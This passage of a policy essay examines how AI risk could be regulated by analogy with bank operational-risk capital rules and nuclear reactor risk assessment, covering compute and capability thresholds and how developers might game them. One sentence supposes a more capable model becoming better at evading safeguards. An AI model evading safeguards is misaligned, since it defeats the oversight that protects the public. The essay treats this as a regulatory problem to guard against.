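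But training compute is a poor measure of how much harm a model could do. It doesn't change with the number of users or the strength of the model's safeguards, whereas the business indicator grows when a bank does more business. A compute threshold can also miss a small model that specialises in something dangerous, such as designing viruses, or one that becomes much more capable with better tools or more time to work on each problem.

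Developers also learn to train models more efficiently. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that took 10²⁵ operations today could be matched with 10²⁴ in a little over three years. A fixed threshold would then miss models as capable as those it was meant to catch. Inflation causes a milder version of this problem in banking. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), some of the Federal Reserve's fixed-dollar thresholds have not been updated in four decades, and the 2026 proposals would index certain thresholds to prices. A regulator could similarly adjust a compute threshold downward, but training efficiency has no equivalent of the consumer price index, and a lower threshold would also catch more harmless models.

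The easiest way to avoid the threshold is to stop training just below it. This can be legitimate, since a smaller model may be safer. It's more worrying if a developer trains a huge model privately and then uses its answers to teach a small one, a technique called distillation. The small model may gain much of the huge model's ability while its own training stays far below the threshold. Two companies could also split the training, with one starting a model and the other finishing it. Basel applies its formula to a whole banking group as well as to its parts, so a bank can't escape the higher rates by splitting into subsidiaries. A compute rule needs a similar provision that adds up all the training behind a model, whoever did it.

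The AI Act does not rely on compute alone. The European Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, and a developer can argue that a model above it does not. This makes the rule harder to game but brings back the judgement that a simple threshold was supposed to replace.

Compute is probably more useful for deciding which models need closer examination than for measuring their risk. Deciding which models to examine is easier than calculating a specific amount of capital, as the Basel formula must. If a compute threshold flags a harmless model, the developer pays for an unnecessary assessment. Missing a dangerous model is a much worse error, so the threshold should be low enough to flag many models that turn out to be safe.

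### Fixed capability thresholds

The other candidate is a fixed test of dangerous abilities. For example, a regulator could require strong safeguards for any model that solves at least half of 100 specified hacking tasks. Companies already set their own thresholds, but here the regulator would choose the tasks, tools and number of attempts so that scores were comparable across developers. Such a test could catch a small, efficient model that a compute threshold would miss.

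But a test score leaves out much of the risk, just as the business indicator does. A model that scores 60% gets the same result however widely the developer releases it. The test also covers only the dangers that its designers thought of. A single pass mark of 50 would treat a score of 51 the same as a score of 100, but differently from a 49. The extra capital that the Federal Reserve requires from the biggest banks has a similar problem, because it now rises in steps of half a percentage point. The Federal Reserve proposes steps of a tenth of a point, and a series of capability thresholds would work in the same way.

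A developer facing this test wants a low score. Suppose a model can solve 55% of tasks of this kind. On a random set of 100 independent tasks, it has about a 13% chance of scoring below 50. If the developer could run five such tests and report only the lowest score, that chance would rise to about 51%. The regulator can prevent this by running the test itself or counting every result.

Changes to the model are harder to police. A developer could remove anything resembling the test tasks from the training data, which would lower the score much more than it lowers the model's general hacking ability. This is like a bank insuring its small, recurring losses, which reduces the measured quantity but leaves most of the danger in place.

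Banning the practice would do harm, as it would with insurance, because removing dangerous material from training data can be a real safety measure. Migueis could not find a simple definition that separated useful insurance from arbitrage. An AI regulator may have a better option: keeping a second set of tasks secret and using it to test the same abilities in a different form. If the model does badly on the public tasks but well on the secret ones, the developer has lowered the score without removing the ability.

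## For which purposes did quantitative models survive?

Banks lost the right to set their minimum capital with their own operational risk models, but they could still use the models for other purposes. People in the industry report that many banks still estimate operational losses to judge how much capital they need above the minimum, prepare for stress tests or plan for a crisis. Similarly, in 1979 the US nuclear regulator withdrew its support for the main result of the first large probabilistic study of reactor accidents, but it then spent decades extending the use of the study's method.

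### What banks did with their models

The Basel framework separates a minimum requirement, called Pillar 1, from supervisory review, called Pillar 2. The standard formula now sets the Pillar 1 minimum for operational risk. Under Pillar 2, a bank makes its own assessment of how much capital it needs, and its supervisor reviews the assessment and can demand more than the minimum. In Britain, the PRA's *Pillar 2A review* (2026) describes the extra requirement as covering risks that Pillar 1 misses or does not sufficiently capture. (The PRA is the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks.)

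Suppose the formula gives a bank a minimum of €720 million, but the bank estimates from its scenarios that it needs €900 million. A supervisor who agrees can add €180 million. If the bank's estimate were only €500 million, it would still have to hold €720 million. A low estimate can therefore save the bank at most €180 million, whereas under the AMA any reduction in the estimate lowered the requirement by the same amount.

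Banks also use models for stress tests. The regulator or the bank specifies a bad event, such as a deep recession, and the model estimates the losses that would follow. Nobody has to estimate how likely the recession is or how much a bank would lose in a one-in-a-thousand year. American banks still share information about their methods. The *AORG FY25 Annual Report* (2025) from RMA, a US industry association, lists surveys of members' practice on stress-test ratios and scenario analysis. Patrick Naim, whose consultancy helps banks build scenarios, writes in *Industrialising the challenge process* that banks also use scenarios to plan for recovery from a crisis and to keep services running through disruptions.

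Some banks gave up the AMA before the EU switched to the formula. *European banks junk op risk modelling*, a Risk.net article from that period, reports that Barclays and BNP Paribas had both dropped it entirely in the first half of the year. The AMA then produced 36% of the €64 billion of operational risk capital at the 22 largest European banks. *Four in five European banks don't model their op risks* found AMA figures at only 23 of 135 banks, so most smaller banks had no such model to keep. These figures cover only regulatory capital, so a bank that left the AMA may have kept running its model internally.

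Evidence that banks kept their models comes mostly from people who work on them. ORX (2024) reports that many banks saw a chance to adapt their AMA models to day-to-day risk management, while others wanted to move modelling staff to new projects. ORX shares the details only with its members, so outsiders can't tell how many banks did which. Risk managers in *Op risk managers say models will survive phase-out of AMA* also expected to keep investing in models as supervisors turned their attention to Pillar 2. Howden's *Pillar 2A under the spotlight* notes that the PRA reaffirmed its expectations on scenario analysis in 2026, but Howden is an insurance broker and benefits when banks worry about such risks.

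The formula may reduce the models' influence on capital. A year after the EU's switch, ORX's *CRR3 one year on* cites official data showing that operational risk makes up a larger share of European banks' risk-weighted assets than before. If the formula's minimum already exceeds a model's figure, the supervisor has little reason to require more capital, and the model affects capital only through the bank's own decisions.

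### The reactor study of 1975

Regulators originally judged reactor safety without using probabilities. They listed the accidents that a plant had to withstand, and engineers built in wide margins, backup systems and physical barriers. Early attempts to calculate the chance of a major accident gave wildly inconsistent answers, according to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* by Wellock (2021), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian. In the mid-1960s, one contractor estimated one major accident in every 500 years of reactor operation. Another estimate put the yearly probability between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion. The Atomic Energy Commission, the regulator at the time, published neither estimate.

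Reactor makers' own figures could be just as implausible. General Electric put the odds of an accident in which a reactor fails to shut down after a routine disturbance at less than 1 in 400 trillion. Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put them between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000.

The commission tried again in 1972, partly because it hoped to persuade the public that reactors were safe. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led a study by nearly 60 experts that combined fault trees with event trees and used data on component failures. They published a draft of the Reactor Safety Study, usually called WASH-1400, in 1974 and the final version in 1975.

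Regulators had long treated a meltdown as a one-in-a-million event. The draft put the yearly probability of a serious accident at about 1 in 17,000 per reactor. Most of the risk came from apparently minor events, such as small leaks, human errors and single faults that disabled several systems at once, rather than from the catastrophic failures that regulators had concentrated on.

The study's summary compared reactor accidents with better-measured dangers such as plane crashes, and critics said this made an uncertain figure look reliable. An official review group could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that the study had "greatly understated" its margins of error. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), successor to the Atomic Energy Commission, accepted these findings in a policy statement. It withdrew any endorsement of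 the summary and no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable (Hendrie, 1979).

The same statement supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment and let the NRC's staff use it to rank accident sequences and compare designs. But the staff could not make the study's probabilities the main basis for any regulatory decision, or estimate a subsystem's absolute probability of failure without adequate data.

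Ten weeks later, a stuck valve and operator errors led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Wellock credits WASH-1400 with identifying the key weaknesses behind the accident. The NRC's policy statement *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995) recounts that the two main investigations of the accident recommended using probabilistic methods more widely. The policy extended their use to all of the agency's regulatory work, as far as the methods and data allowed.

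### Why reactors were easier to model

A reactor contains thousands of parts that fail often enough for their failures to be counted. If 100 plants each test a pump once a month for 15 years, they produce 18,000 results. If the pumps fail to start once in 1,000 attempts, about 18 of those tests will fail, which is enough to estimate the failure rate to within about 24%. *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt, 2021) gives failure rates for valves, pumps, generators and other equipment in American plants, based mostly on data from 2006 to 2020.

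Counting how often single parts fail does not show how often they fail together. If two pumps each fail once in 1,000 attempts, independently of each other, both will fail once in a million attempts. If 5% of each pump's failures instead came from a cause that stopped both, such as a shared manufacturing defect, both would fail about once in 20,000 attempts, or 50 times as often. The official review of WASH-1400 found the study's margins of error too narrow, partly because the study could not quantify such common causes.

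Engineers could use 15 years of data because pumps and valves change slowly. They could also draw on experience with older designs when assessing new ones. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, notes that the navy's submarine reactors provided the best available experience for the first nuclear power plants. AI developers can use test results from earlier models too, but a safeguard that held against last year's model may fail against a more capable one that is better at evading it.

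Nuclear analysts also slowly came to share methods. In 1995 the NRC still thought that plants' own risk studies varied too much to support regulatory decisions, and urged the industry to standardise their methods, assumptions and level of detail. Banks had the same problem under the AMA. But reactor operators' figures did not automatically set their safety requirements, so the regulator could use the studies for other purposes while the methods improved. The NRC now has its own standardised risk models for American plants, which use the data that Ma and colleagues update, whereas bank supervisors had no equivalent for the AMA.

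Nuclear plants still had to meet fixed safety requirements for barriers and backup systems, whatever their risk models showed. These layers of protection, called defence in depth, limit the damage if the model is wrong. *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System*, from the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety, describes defence in depth as a way to compensate for weaknesses in the understanding of risk.

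Some uses did not require plentiful failure data. The NRC also accepted probabilistic methods for nuclear waste repositories, which must contain waste for thousands of years and have no comparable operating record. It treated the results as only part of what an applicant needed for a licence. Repositories are a closer precedent for AI than reactor pumps are, although rock and groundwater don't adapt to safeguards.

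### A number that decides and a number that informs

The NRC's *Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulation* (1999) distinguishes "risk-based" decisions, which depend solely on a numerical risk estimate, from "risk-informed" decisions, which also depend on factors such as engineering margins, operating experience and defence in depth. The NRC declined to endorse the risk-based approach, mainly because nobody could be sure that a reactor model was complete. It still allowed the use of probabilistic calculations to show compliance with particular limits, such as those on radiation doses.

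The AMA was close to risk-based because an approved model's output set the capital requirement. Pillar 2 is closer to risk-informed because the supervisor can weigh the model's output against other evidence, and the formula still sets a minimum.

Regulators can give risk estimates more weight as methods improve. The NRC's 2026 rules for new reactors, known as Part 53, offer applicants a voluntary route that makes risk assessment central to decisions such as which equipment counts as safety-critical. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) contrasts this with the older rules, under which risk assessment is largely complementary. The change came half a century after WASH-1400, and risk estimates are still not the only basis for decisions. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) describes a fixed radiation dose limit of 25 rem for certain accidents, alongside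 requirements for defence in depth.

### How accurate must an AI estimate be?

The table applies this distinction to five uses of AI risk estimates. The accuracy standards are inferences from the bank and nuclear cases and from the arithmetic below, and no regulator has adopted them.

| Use | What the estimate must get right | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking safeguards | Which one prevents more harm | Errors smaller than the gap between them |
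| Finding the step that drives a risk | Which step matters most | Often within a factor of two or three |
| Choosing evaluations | Which input is most uncertain | Realistic ranges, even if the central values are poor |
| Pricing insurance | The average payout | Errors smaller than the margin in the premium |
| Approving a release | Whether total risk is below a limit | Errors smaller than the distance to the limit |

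Errors in the size of a danger cancel out when a developer compares two safeguards against it, but not when the safeguards act on different dangers. Suppose one safeguard halves an expected harm of $300 million a year, and another removes 80% of a different expected harm of $100 million a year. The first prevents $150 million of harm a year and the second $80 million, but the second would prevent more if the harm it acts on were more than about 1.9 times the estimate. A developer therefore needs better estimates to choose between a defence against cyberattacks and one against epidemics than to compare two defences against the same attack.

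To find the step that matters most to a risk, an analyst can calculate how much the total risk would rise if AI made one step certain to succeed, and repeat this for each step. If attackers already complete a step 90% of the time, improving it could raise the total by only 11%. Improving a step with an estimated 30% success rate could more than triple the total. Even if that step's true rate were 60%, improving it could still raise the total by two-thirds, so it would still matter more than the first step.

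When a developer uses a model to choose evaluations, the width of each input's range matters more than its middle. If a model multiplies six inputs with independent errors, five uncertain by a factor of 2 and one by a factor of 10, the total is uncertain by a factor of about 16. Measuring the most uncertain input exactly would reduce that to less than 5, while measuring one of the others would leave it at about 15. If overconfident experts gave the most uncertain input a narrow range, the developer would probably run the wrong test.

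An insurer needs an absolute figure, but it can protect itself against some error. If a policy pays $10 million and the insurer expects a claim with a 1% chance each year, the average payout is $100,000 a year. An annual premium of $150,000 would cover a true chance of up to 1.5%, ignoring expenses. With 1,000 independent policies, a true chance of 2% would produce about 20 claims a year instead of 10, so the insurer could soon notice the error and raise its price. It could not detect an error this way for a catastrophe that happens once in a thousand years.

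Insurers also cap what they pay. A policy with a $1 billion cap costs the insurer the same whether a disaster does $1 billion or $1 trillion of damage, so its price contains almost no information about the largest losses. Competition also affects the price. Risk.net reports that cyber insurance premiums fell in 2025 even though attacks were becoming more frequent and severe.

Approving a release is the most demanding use when the estimate is near the limit. Suppose the limit for a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 per year. The earlier six-step estimate of 1 in 10,000, with each step uncertain by a factor of 2, would pass even at its high end of 1 in 1,800 if the errors were independent. If all the errors were in the same direction, the high end would be 1 in 156, more than six times the limit. The estimate can therefore justify approval only if someone can show that the errors are mostly independent.

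A risk estimate may be good enough to justify delaying an AI model's release even if it is too uncertain to justify approving it. A regulator could set fixed requirements for every model and demand further safeguards or tests if the estimate was high. The developer would still prefer a low estimate, but, like a bank under Pillar 2, could use it to avoid only the additional requirements.

### Would anyone act on an estimate that does not bind?

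The main objection to using estimates only as information is that companies and regulators could ignore them, and the reactor case gives this some support. WASH-1400's draft drew attention to small failures and human error more than four years before Three Mile Island, but according to Wellock, the NRC used the study's insights in its regulations only after the accident. The NRC's advisory committee also worried that arbitrary appeals to defence in depth could keep useful risk information out of decisions.

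Banks also provide some evidence for the objection. Nedim Baruh of JPMorganChase recalls that managers accepted scenarios more readily when regulators required them. He now finds interest, but also scepticism about whether the results are robust enough for critical decisions. Some of that scepticism may be healthy, since the earlier acceptance came from the rules and was not evidence that the estimates were accurate. But without the AMA's requirements, many banks might never have built their loss databases or held scenario workshops.

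A binding threshold might have made the reactor study less useful. If the NRC had required every plant to prove a meltdown probability below one in a million, a result of 1 in 17,000 would have threatened the whole industry. Reactor makers would have had a strong reason to produce lower figures, as banks did under the AMA, and General Electric's 1 in 400 trillion suggests they could have done so. The finding about small failures might then have been lost in the effort to pass.

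Regulators can also require a risk assessment without basing their decisions on the result alone. In 1988 the NRC asked reactor operators to examine their plants for weaknesses that could lead to severe accidents. Operators used risk assessment to find them, although the commission did not consider the results a complete basis for regulatory decisions. Pillar 2 similarly requires a bank to assess its own capital needs and justify its assessment to its supervisor.

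A regulator could require an AI developer to publish which step contributes most to each estimated risk, and either reduce that contribution by a set date or explain why not. The regulator could enforce this even if the total risk estimate were wrong by a factor of ten. But if it accepted any explanation, the estimate would have no more influence than a voluntary one.
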